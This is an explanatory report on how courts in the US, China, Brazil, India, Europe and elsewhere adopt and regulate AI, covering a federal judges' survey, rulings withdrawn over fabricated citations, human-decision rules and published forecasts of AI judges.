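Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a survey in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active judges in the federal bankruptcy, district and appeals courts, and reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). Linna believes it is the first survey of judges' AI use to draw a random sample, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*. Of the 112 judges who answered, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, 22.4% used one at least weekly, and 5.4% (six judges) used one daily. The most widely used tool was the AI research feature in the legal database Westlaw, which 38.4% had used, followed by ChatGPT at 28.6%.

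The judges could tick as many tasks as they liked:

| Task | Share of 110 judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting letters, articles and other papers not filed in a case | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing orders, opinions and other filed documents | 2.7% |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other filed documents | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

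Two judges reported using AI to make decisions. The question did not distinguish deciding a case from choosing a hearing date, so their answers are weak evidence that either judge let AI decide a case.

Fifteen judges reported using one of the listed tools, three of them weekly, but then ticked "I don't use AI in my work." Some may not think of a feature inside Westlaw as AI. The share of judges who use AI is about 62% based on the question about tools and 49% based on the later question.

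A third of the judges let their staff use AI, 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it and 24.1% have no official policy. These categories don't reliably show what judges allow. One judge who prohibits AI still lets clerks use it for research on Westlaw, while another who encourages it doesn't allow it to write any part of an order or opinion. Several admitted they did not know what their clerks were doing. Most judges (61.1%) had not been offered AI training by the court administration or were unsure whether they had.

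With 112 answers, chance could move a figure near 50% by nine points in either direction. That margin doesn't account for the 390 judges who did not reply, who may care less about AI or be more reluctant to admit using it. Only six appeals judges answered, too few to describe that group. The survey also left out state judges, who make up most of the country's judiciary. Its answers are a year old.

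### Withdrawn rulings and cautious state courts

Many of the judges' comments mentioned other judges' mistakes with AI. In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix after a lawyer pointed out false quotations and misreported outcomes. Henry Wingate replaced his faulty order in the Mississippi diversity case the same month. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released in October 2025, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and Wingate wrote that a clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with a draft. Both drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

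The survey also describes a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write its own version. Ten of the eleven cases the tool cited were fake. A judge had heard of an AI transcript summary that included a witness who never testified. Even research tools linked to a legal database can misstate what a real case decided. One judge would seriously consider resigning after publishing an opinion with invented citations, a much stronger deterrent than the prospect of being sued.

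In July 2025 the Administrative Office of the US Courts issued interim guidance that lets federal courts use AI but cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to it.

State courts were even more cautious. *Courts remain slow to AI adoption* (Warren, 2025) reports on a survey by the Thomson Reuters Institute and a policy group of the National Center for State Courts. Only 17% of respondents worked in courts that had introduced generative AI, and another 17% expected their courts to do so within a year. More than two-thirds of respondents' courts did not allow AI for court business, and the figure was above 80% in county and municipal courts. According to ABA Journal's *Judged by an Algorithm*, an earlier Thomson Reuters survey, from 2024, found that fewer than 10% of general courts were using generative AI or planned to within a year. The two surveys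 may have reached different kinds of courts, so they are only weak evidence of a rise.

Courts may also acquire AI without choosing it. More than 80% of respondents to the 2025 survey had systems for case management, documents or electronic filing, and Warren notes that vendors are adding features to such products that summarise files and build timelines. A court that bans AI could therefore receive it in a software update. Thomson Reuters itself sells Westlaw and CoCounsel, an AI assistant that 20.6% of the federal judges had used. Clio, a legal software company, is also trying to sell to courts and has hired the AAA's president, Bridget McCormack, to lead that business, according to Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion*.

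### Court systems in China, Brazil and India

China's courts use software at more stages of a case than American courts do. Shanghai's "206 System", which dates from 2017, checks whether the evidence in a criminal file is complete. Other programs find similar past cases for the judge, and some flag draft judgments that depart from the usual result. In 2024 a court in Shenzhen introduced a language model that helps judges at every stage, from the filing of a claim to the drafting of a judgment. That December China unveiled a national platform, which an official quoted by the ABA Journal described as a legal assistant for judges with rising caseloads.

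In a December 2022 opinion, China's Supreme People's Court barred AI from deciding cases in place of judges, however advanced it becomes. Judges may use its output only as a reference, can decline to use it, and remain responsible for their rulings. The opinion also told courts to build a basic system of AI support by 2025 and a more complete one by 2030. Alerts triggered by a judge's draft may matter more than the formal limit, because the judge may have to justify the draft to superiors who influence promotions. American immigration officers, who also answer to superiors, rarely overrode a risk tool when it recommended detention.

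Brazil has about 80 million pending cases. In 2018, its Supreme Federal Tribunal began developing Victor, a program that sorts incoming appeals by the recurring constitutional question they raise. In December 2024, the court added MARIA, which drafts summaries and case reports. The National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, issued its first AI rules in August 2020 and replaced them in March 2025 with rules that cover generative AI. Between those dates, it opened an investigation into a federal judge whose ruling cited precedents that ChatGPT had invented.

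Brazil's 2025 rules require a judge to review AI output and take full responsibility for the ruling, and they ban programs that predict crime from personal traits. Unlike the European Commission's guidance, they treat AI drafting under a judge's instructions and supervision as low-risk. Judges don't have to mention in the ruling that they used generative AI, so a losing party may never find out.

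Indian courts mostly use AI for tasks other than deciding cases. The government's Press Information Bureau lists transcription, translation and SUPACE, a research tool for the Supreme Court. LiveLaw's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary* reports that Kerala's High Court has gone further than most by requiring its district courts to transcribe witness testimony with Adalat AI. But the court prohibits using generative AI to draft judgments or predict outcomes, according to Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm* (2025). Gujarat's High Court also bars the use of AI for reasoning or weighing evidence, and judges and staff who break the rules face discipline, according to a summary in the Universidad de los Andes' *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial and Court Administration*.

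### Estonia's "robot judge" and Germany's payment orders

In March 2019 Wired reported that Estonia's justice ministry had asked the government's chief data officer to design a "robot judge" for small claims of up to €7,000. Newspapers and law journals repeated the story for years. In February 2022 the ministry denied it, stating that Estonia had no such project and no ambition to replace human judges. The ministry was looking for procedural steps to automate. Many articles had called Estonia the first country with AI judges, and anyone who relied on them to measure adoption would have counted a system that did not exist.

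German courts use a computer to issue payment orders for unpaid debts. A creditor who is owed €900 for a sofa, for example, can apply online by entering the debtor's name, the amount and a code for the type of claim. The computer checks that the form is complete and consistent, then issues the order. Court staff deal with applications that the program rejects or flags. The debtor has two weeks to object and does not have to give a reason. If the debtor objects, either side can take the case to an ordinary court. Otherwise, the creditor can obtain an enforcement order, which allows bailiffs to seize property, and the debtor has another two weeks to contest that order.

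The program therefore has a deciding role, but in a procedure where the court decides very little. The court tells the debtor in the order that it has not examined whether the creditor is entitled to the money. The program never applies the law of sale to the sofa, so the procedure is not adjudication, at least until someone objects and a judge takes over. The program follows fixed rules and needs no AI.

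The EU regulation on the European order for payment, which has applied since December 2008, similarly lets a court use an automated procedure to examine an application in a cross-border case, even though the examination covers whether the claim appears to be founded. In England and Wales, the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 authorises an automated procedure for criminal cases, in which a person accused of certain minor offences can plead guilty online and accept an automatic conviction and a standard penalty.

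These procedures rely on silence or consent. Michigan's MiDAS system also relied on silence, which it treated as evidence of fraud. The German version is safer because the order contains no accusation, the debtor can object for free without giving reasons, and a judge then considers the case afresh. A debtor who has moved or cannot read the letter may still lose a case they would have won.

### Laws that require a human decision

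The EU has the most detailed rules. Under its AI Act, a program is high-risk if it helps a court research facts and law or apply the law to the facts. The maker of such a program must test it, document it and design it so that a person can oversee and override it, and the court must assign trained people to do so. The European Commission gives the example of a program for repetitive claims, such as hundreds of passengers suing over the same cancelled flight. The program extracts the facts, finds similar past decisions and suggests passages for the judgment. The Commission assesses these functions together because their joint output may materially influence the outcome, so a maker can't avoid the rules by presenting each function as clerical.

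These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force six days earlier (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Until then, European courts can use drafting software without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements.

Recital 61 of the EU AI Act reserves the final decision for a human, but it imposes no duties itself, because recitals only help courts interpret a law. The binding articles require human oversight, a weaker condition. National constitutions are a firmer obstacle to replacing judges. Germany's, for example, entrusts judicial power to them. Recital 61 also counts tools used in arbitration as high-risk when the result has legal effects for the parties, so a European equivalent of the AAA's AI Arbitrator would probably qualify. The German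 payment-order program probably falls outside the Act, because another recital excludes software that only executes rules written by people.

In January 2023, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ruled that an insurer should waive the fees for an autistic child's therapy. His judgment included his questions to ChatGPT and its answers, one of which was that Colombian law exempted such children from the fees. In ruling T-323 of August 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court held that he had not violated due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before he consulted the chatbot. But the court also ruled that AI may not replace a judge's reasoning, required judges to be open about using it and to check its output, and ordered the judiciary's governing council to write guidelines, which the council did that December.

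This ruling is consistent with the Quebec annulment because both courts looked at whether a person had done the reasoning. The Cartagena judge had reasons of his own that would stand without the ChatGPT passages, whereas the Quebec arbitrator's award rested on sources that did not exist. Courts can more easily check who did the reasoning when a judge prints the chatbot conversation in the judgment than when the judge conceals it.

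India has the strictest proposal. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), published as a draft in June 2026 and open for comment until 15 July, would cover every court in the country, as well as tribunals and commissions that decide disputes. No judge could reach an outcome by algorithm alone or solely from AI-generated analysis, and no authority could relax that ban. The draft also forbids any use of AI to score a person's risk of fleeing, reoffending or lying, so the American bail and sentencing scores would seem to be illegal in an Indian court.

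The draft is more permissive about other uses. Courts would have to presume in favour of responsible adoption and record their reasons for refusing a tool. They would also have to audit each tool at least once a year, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *AI Can Assist, Not Decide Cases, Says SC Draft Rules* (2026). Officers would have to take reasonable care to verify AI output, but the officer responsible could skip this by recording a reason in writing, which weakens the human check. A magistrate could presumably give a heavy workload as the reason.

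The regulations were still a draft in late November 2026. Even after adoption, the chief justice of each High Court would choose when they take effect in that court's area, so they could start years apart. Indian judges already face consequences under existing law. When a trial court relied on precedents that AI had made up, the Supreme Court called this "misconduct" rather than an ordinary error, according to Chambers and Partners' *Use of artificial intelligence (AI) in courts*.

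In December 2025, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, published non-binding guidelines that advise judges to keep decisions in human hands, disclose their use of AI and verify its output. UNESCO began work on them after its survey of judges, lawyers and other court professionals in 96 countries found that 44% had used AI tools for work, but only 9% had received guidelines or training from their organisations.

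### Why insist on a human judge?

One argument for these rules is that a court's power depends on human reasons. Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) summarises an article by the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira, who argues that a court may bind the parties only if a human judge has written a justification for the particular case and can defend it. He thinks statistical systems can't supply a justification because they produce correlations. That is a fair criticism of a COMPAS score, which gave Eric Loomis no reason he could contest. It is less convincing against a language model, which in a tenancy dispute can discuss the tenant's photographs and the wording of the lease. The requirement to defend the justification is harder for a model to meet, because it can't answer for its reasons afterwards. A human judge can, but she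 rarely has to, since she doesn't testify about her judgments and is immune from damages for them.

Roy Ferguson, who decides family and civil cases as a private judge, told the ABA Journal that AI fails on credibility, empathy and mercy. Credibility matters when witnesses contradict each other, a situation the experiments with GPT-5 and other models did not test. Mercy matters in sentencing and family cases, but few people want it in a dispute over an invoice. Ferguson also said he asked an AI tool whether anyone in the justice system should rely on AI, and it answered "no". This is weak evidence, since a differently worded question might have produced the opposite answer.

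Several judges in the federal survey worried that if clerks stop doing research and analysis, courts will eventually have fewer people skilled enough to notice when a machine is wrong. One judge pointed out that the undergraduates of 2025 will be the law clerks of 2030. This concern applies at least as much to AI that assists judges, which the rules allow, as to AI that replaces them.

The main reply is that people already go without a decision. The German broadcaster DW reports that India has about 55 million pending cases, more than 180,000 of which have been in trial for over 30 years, and that a court in Uttar Pradesh acquitted three men who had spent 38 years in prison. A 2018 government paper estimated that clearing the backlog would take 324 years at the courts' pace then.

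Small gains in output can shrink a backlog much faster, so this argument doesn't necessarily require AI judges. Suppose a court receives 1,000 cases a year, decides 1,010 and has 3,240 waiting. The backlog falls by ten cases a year and would take 324 years to clear. Warren reports that American court staff who use AI expected it to save them 2.8 hours a week over the next year, or 7% of a 40-hour week. If the court decided 7% more cases, it would clear the backlog in about 40 years. The staff expected to save nearly nine hours a week in eight years' time, and a proportional increase in decisions would clear the backlog in about 14 years.

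But these gains depend on the number of new cases staying the same. If AI also helped people file 7% more claims, the wait would go back up to about 300 years. Federal judges in the survey complained that people without lawyers were already using AI to produce long, plausible and often frivolous filings. If filings keep growing, courts will have to spend less human time on each case and will face more pressure to let software decide the simplest ones.

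The law professor Eugene Volokh told the ABA Journal that if respected evaluators, comparing rulings without knowing who wrote them, routinely found AI's as good as human judges' or better, many people would switch to AI because it was cheaper. The retired judge Herbert Dixon Jr. agreed that AI judging would gain acceptance gradually, starting with short proceedings based on documents, but did not expect it in his generation. He thought public acceptance was the biggest obstacle.

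The German payment order could be a model for a compromise on small claims. Software could issue a reasoned decision based on the documents, and the decision would take effect unless either party asked for a human judge within a few weeks. Everyone would keep the right to a judge, and judges would have more time for people who wanted one. The EU's recital and India's draft both seem to rule this out, but they would allow a judge to sign 60 AI drafts in an afternoon, which arguably gives the parties less real human judgment. None of these rules sets a minimum review time or requires courts to publish how often judges change a draft.

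### Dates

| Courts | Working system | Official permission | Routine use | Deciding role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts, generative AI | By 2025 | July 2025, interim guidance | Weekly or daily for 22% of surveyed judges in December 2025 | None |
| China | 2017, Shanghai's 206 System | December 2022, national opinion | No reliable figures | Ruled out in 2022 |
| Brazil | From 2018, Victor | August 2020, replaced March 2025 | No reliable figures | None; a judge must review |
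| India | By 2021, SUPACE | Kerala's policy in 2025; national draft June 2026 | Transcription in Kerala's district courts | Ruled out in the draft |
| Estonia's "robot judge" | Never built | None | None | None |
| German payment orders | Early 1980s | 1977, by statute | Nationwide by 2007 | Since the early 1980s, for undisputed debts |

Courts in China and Brazil were using the tools before national rules existed, and the rules then confirmed uses that judges had already accepted. Germany's parliament instead changed the code of civil procedure to allow machine processing several years before any court had a working system. The change caused little controversy because any debtor could still insist on a judge.

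## Published forecasts of AI judges

People have predicted machine judges since at least the 1960s. Few gave a date, and many asked only whether a machine could decide cases, not whether anyone would let it. Today's expert forecasts have clearer dates but are still mostly about AI's abilities. In a spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to outperform leading professionals in every desk job by 2050, assuming it happens this century. The only forecast directly about AI deciding court cases seems to be a small betting market on Brazil.

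### Predicting judges and replacing them

In 1963 the American lawyer Reed Lawlor argued in the ABA Journal that computers would be able to analyse past judicial decisions and predict new ones. A year earlier, an article in the same journal had called the idea "nonsense cubed". Lawlor was largely right, since by about 2019 programs could correctly predict the outcomes of some kinds of case roughly 80% of the time. But he did not forecast that programs would take over judges' work.

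It is easy to go from programs that predict rulings to programs that make them. A 2017 post on the UK Human Rights Blog discussed a University College London program that predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, and suggested that such tools might "soon" provide everything from in-house legal advice to "final adjudication". Nearly ten years later, chatbots give legal advice to anyone who asks, but no court appears to leave final adjudication of contested cases to a program. The prediction about adjudication can't strictly be proved wrong, because "soon" has no deadline.

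*Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (D'Amato, 1977) presented a computer judge as a theoretical exercise and assumed for the sake of argument that the law gives one answer to every case. D'Amato would have started with questions that arise before the merits, such as whether the court has jurisdiction and which state's law applies. One side nearly always gains from arguing about these endlessly, and he thought the public would rather have a cheap, prompt answer than a perfect one. He considered criminal cases the worst place to begin. He also thought small claims were a poor choice, because they usually depend on disputed facts.

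He gave no date, but two of his expectations can be checked. He picked choice of law as a safe subject for a computer. GPT-5 gave the expected answer every time when Posner and Saran tested it on a choice-of-law question, but no court lets a program decide such questions. He also expected that few decisions on the merits would be automated and that the main effect would come before trial, when both sides could type in the facts they hoped to prove, see who would win and perhaps drop the case. The American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator does something similar, although it works from one side's submission.

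### Susskind's forecasts

Richard Susskind, who helped build the Latent Damage System, became technology adviser to England's most senior judge in 1998. Soon afterwards, according to the Law Gazette, he predicted that within 15 years the internet would be the "natural first port of call" for information or guidance. He also expected courts to have secure networks, online resources for lawyers, video links and electronic filing. The Gazette's writer found that the internet prediction came true well ahead of time and that courts generally had the rest. Anyone can check these predictions because each involves a deadline or a facility that a court either has or lacks.

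Susskind has been less specific about who will decide cases. Legal Futures' *Susskind advocates role of AI in transforming courts* (2020) reports a lecture that year in which he described AI "front ends" to the justice system, which companies, charities or educational bodies might run. These would tell people their chances of success and could provide automated determinations, leaving the courts for cases that need a judge. This describes a possibility and has no date. More recently, in the American Arbitration Association's *Systems vs. Mindsets*, he resisted the question of whether AI will replace judges and asked instead whether "governments or markets" will create alternatives that are faster, cheaper and more trusted than courts. Forecasts about this are harder to score, but it may be the better question, because courts can lose cases to a rival service even if no machine is appointed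 as a judge.

English judges have made predictions too. A former Lord Chief Justice, quoted in Legal Futures' *Lord Chief Justice hails potential of big data and AI*, did not believe algorithms would replace judges but expected them to give preliminary legal advice, which chatbots now do. In a speech that the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026) published in April, the speaker expected machines to inform or provide the resolution of many disputes, small ones first and perhaps large ones later, while judges would still develop legal principles. The speech gave no dates.

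### A 40% "probability of computerisation"

The best-known estimate of how easily judges could be replaced comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which ranked 702 occupations from least to most open to computerisation. Judges came 271st, with a probability of 40%, and lawyers 115th, with 3.5%. The legal commentator Lat noted in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* that this suggests judges might be easier to replace than lawyers.

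Frey and Osborne reached their figures in three steps:

1. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. The test was whether existing computer-controlled equipment could do every task in the job, given enough data.
2. They described each of the 702 occupations by nine scores from a US government database, including finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and persuasion.
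3. They trained a classifier on the 70 labelled occupations, and it estimated how likely each of the 702 was to be automatable.

Judges were among the 70, and the researchers had labelled them not automatable. The 40% therefore reflects how much a judge's nine scores resemble those of jobs in the automatable group. The figures for other legal jobs show how rough this measure is:

| Occupation | Probability | Label given by hand |
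|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 3.5% | Not automatable |
| Arbitrators, mediators and conciliators | 6% | None |
| Judges and magistrates | 40% | Not automatable |
| Judges' law clerks | 41% | Automatable |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 64% | None |
| Interviewers who assess eligibility for government programmes | 70% | None |

Arbitrators do much the same work as judges, but their estimated probability of automation is less than a sixth as high, perhaps because the database groups them with mediators, whose job is to negotiate.

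The absence of robot judges after 13 years neither confirms nor refutes the 40% estimate. Frey and Osborne estimated what computers could potentially do over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two" for the most exposed jobs. They did not predict how many jobs employers would actually automate, and they left out regulation and public acceptance. In principle, one could check whether about 40% of the occupations rated near 40% turn out to be automatable, but only after agreeing on a deadline. The ranking of adjudicative jobs has held up a little better. Software took deciding roles in benefit offices, near the top of the range, long before it made any progress in contested court cases. But arbitration, near the bottom, is where an institution first offered AI-drafted awards.

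A judge and a technologist rejected the number in Stanford Law School's *Will Tech Steal Judge Jobs?* (2015). Andrew Peck, the judge who had approved predictive coding three years earlier, called the idea of replacing judges "absurd" because computers could not handle the variety of legal issues or find the facts. The technologist Jerry Kaplan called the study's conclusion "nonsense" because computers could not easily take account of context and mitigating circumstances. Judges' jobs have been safe so far, as both expected, but their reasons have weakened. Current language models can discuss mitigating circumstances at length, though finding disputed facts remains hard. In the same article, Joshua Lenon, a lawyer at the software company Clio, predicted that online dispute systems would handle cases first, so that judges would mostly rule on fine points of law.

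### Robot judges by 2070

In October 2020 Terence Mauri, an AI writer and founder of the think tank Hack Future Lab, predicted that robot judges would be "commonplace" in the UK within 50 years. Connelly (2020), in *Robot judges determining guilt through speech and body temperature*, reported this alongside the mistaken story about Estonia's "robot judge". Euro Weekly News' *Robots that can detect guilt will replace human judges by 2070* (2020) gave a more precise version, in which robots would be the norm in most criminal and civil hearings in England and Wales by 2070. Their cameras would track speech patterns, body temperature and hand and eye movements to detect dishonesty with 99.9% accuracy.

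This forecast has a place, a date and a threshold, so people will be able to score it in 2070. Its claim about accuracy is already weak. The Gradient's *Can AI Let Justice Be Done?* criticises the premise that such cues reveal lies, and no published lie detector comes near 99.9%. Even at that rate, a machine that assessed 200 statements in a trial would get at least one wrong in 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18% of trials, if its mistakes were independent.

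In March 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus (2021) opened a question titled *What percentage of predictions about "robotic judges" in 2070 will Terence Mauri get right?* The median answer from 22 forecasters was 7.7%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1.4% to 14.6%. The question covered Mauri's whole set of predictions, which it did not list, so the median is not an estimate of the chance of robot judges. Someone who thought robot judges quite likely could still give a low answer because they doubted his claims about body temperature. The site set its scoring date two days after the question opened, so forecasters had little reason to revise their answers when ChatGPT came out.

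### Chief Justice Roberts

John Roberts, the US Chief Justice, devoted his annual report of 31 December 2023 to AI. He predicted that "human judges will be around for a while" and that AI would significantly affect judicial work, particularly in trial courts, according to Howe's *AI won't displace human judges, but will affect judiciary*. The first prediction has held for nearly three years, but "a while" is too vague to make this much of a test. Scoring the second would require an agreed definition of "significant".

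He based this on a comparison with tennis, where many tournaments have replaced human line judges with cameras because a ball either hits the line or doesn't. Legal decisions, by contrast, "often involve gray areas", as Fortune (2024) quotes him. That fits contested cases but not an undisputed €900 debt for a sofa. The comparison also omits that a tournament's organisers can replace their line judges before the next match, while nobody has that power over federal judges.

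### Slow spread or fast?

The fullest general argument for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do serious harm. One of their examples is criminal risk prediction, where agencies still mostly use simple statistical formulas with a few hand-picked factors. The PSA is one such formula. They also cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

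The argument that courts will adopt AI quickly starts from the steep fall in the price of a given quality of AI output. But software already costs courts little compared with judges' time. Suppose a model drafts a ruling in the tenant's deposit case for $1, and a judge whose time costs $150 an hour spends half an hour checking it. A free draft would cut the $76 total by about 1%, while dropping the check would cut it by 99%. Cheaper AI therefore gives courts little reason to buy more software, but it makes human review look expensive by comparison.

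Chatbots also spread without any institution having to buy them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the judge in Cartagena quoted it in a judgment two months later. Developers had to build each legal expert system for a legal purpose and then find a buyer. GPT-5 can determine which state's law governs a car accident, though nobody designed it for that and courts had not asked for it. Staff can now use a chatbot for legal work at organisations that once waited years for a usable legal product.

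In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *From legal scarcity to legal abundance*, Toronto law professor Benjamin Alarie discusses his new book, which argues that AI could make legal help and decisions plentiful where they are now scarce. He finds legal scholars too pessimistic. Countries with long queues for a hearing would have the most to gain.

Much of the evidence for rapid adoption concerns individuals, who can start using a chatbot without permission, while the electricity comparison concerns organisations that have to change how they work. The underlying disagreement is whether informal use will push institutions to change faster than they did before. Factories are an imperfect guide because switching to electricity could require a new building, while a judge who wants an AI draft needs only a web browser.

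### When experts expect AI to match professionals

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its standing panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that meets two conditions:

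- It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert put the chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100 at 80%. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Headlines tend to quote the date alone, but it applies only within that 80%. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a rough overall chance:

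- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

Judging is a mainly non-physical occupation, so the definition covers it. But the definition is met only when AI has overtaken people in every such occupation, and AI could outperform judges many years before then.

These forecasts also change quickly. The panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete with 80% reliability software tasks that take a person about 3.4 hours. The best AI was at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and an Anthropic model reached 3 hours 6 minutes before it closed. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that every forecaster it tracks who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, whereas only one did so during 2025. The 2050 date is therefore best read as opinion as of May 2026.

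### Why ability is not authority

Even an exact date for AGI would not tell us when AI will decide cases, because somebody also has to give the system authority. The chance that AI is deciding some type of case by a given year can be written as:

P(decides) = P(able) × P(authorised if able) + P(not able) × P(authorised if not able)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 90% chance of being able to decide small claims well by 2035, and that lawmakers have a 10% chance of authorising it if it is able and a 5% chance if it isn't. The overall chance of authorisation is then 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 9.5%. Making ability certain raises this only to 10%, while doubling the chance that lawmakers authorise a capable AI to 20% raises it to 18.5%. The forecast should still include the chance of authorisation without ability, because MiDAS showed that a system can be adopted even when it doesn't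 work well.

Some legal scholars think better models would not affect authorisation. De Oliveira's argument about human reasons, summarised on Legal Theory Blog, would exclude even a perfect model. Lat, by contrast, thinks authority could grow out of small experiments. While awaiting trial over a traffic ticket, he wrote that he would have accepted a ruling from a "judge-bot", and he suggests trying AI in minor cases if the parties consent and can appeal to a human.

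Forecasting questions often mix ability with legal permission. Manifold's *Will an AI be capable of substituting for a high-quality criminal defense lawyer before 2030?* seems to be about ability, and documented success in realistic simulations can count as evidence. But one user commented that they would bet on "yes" if the question didn't include representing clients in court, which is partly a matter of licensing.

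The market on judicial authority is Manifold's *Will the Brazilian judiciary introduce some kind of AI jurisdiction before 2030?*, which stood at 49% in October 2025. An optional AI court might count as "yes", but a program that only checks whether a claim falls under an existing precedent would not, nor would one that decides civil servants' requests for benefits.

The 49% is weak evidence, because few people had traded in the market and thinly traded markets often stay near 50%. It also looks too high. Brazil's current rules require a judge to stay in charge of every ruling, so a "yes" would probably need the National Council of Justice or the legislature to drop that requirement within about three years. The market's rules also exclude AI decisions that a court presents as a human judge's, so the answer would be "no" even if every judge in Brazil signed AI drafts unread.
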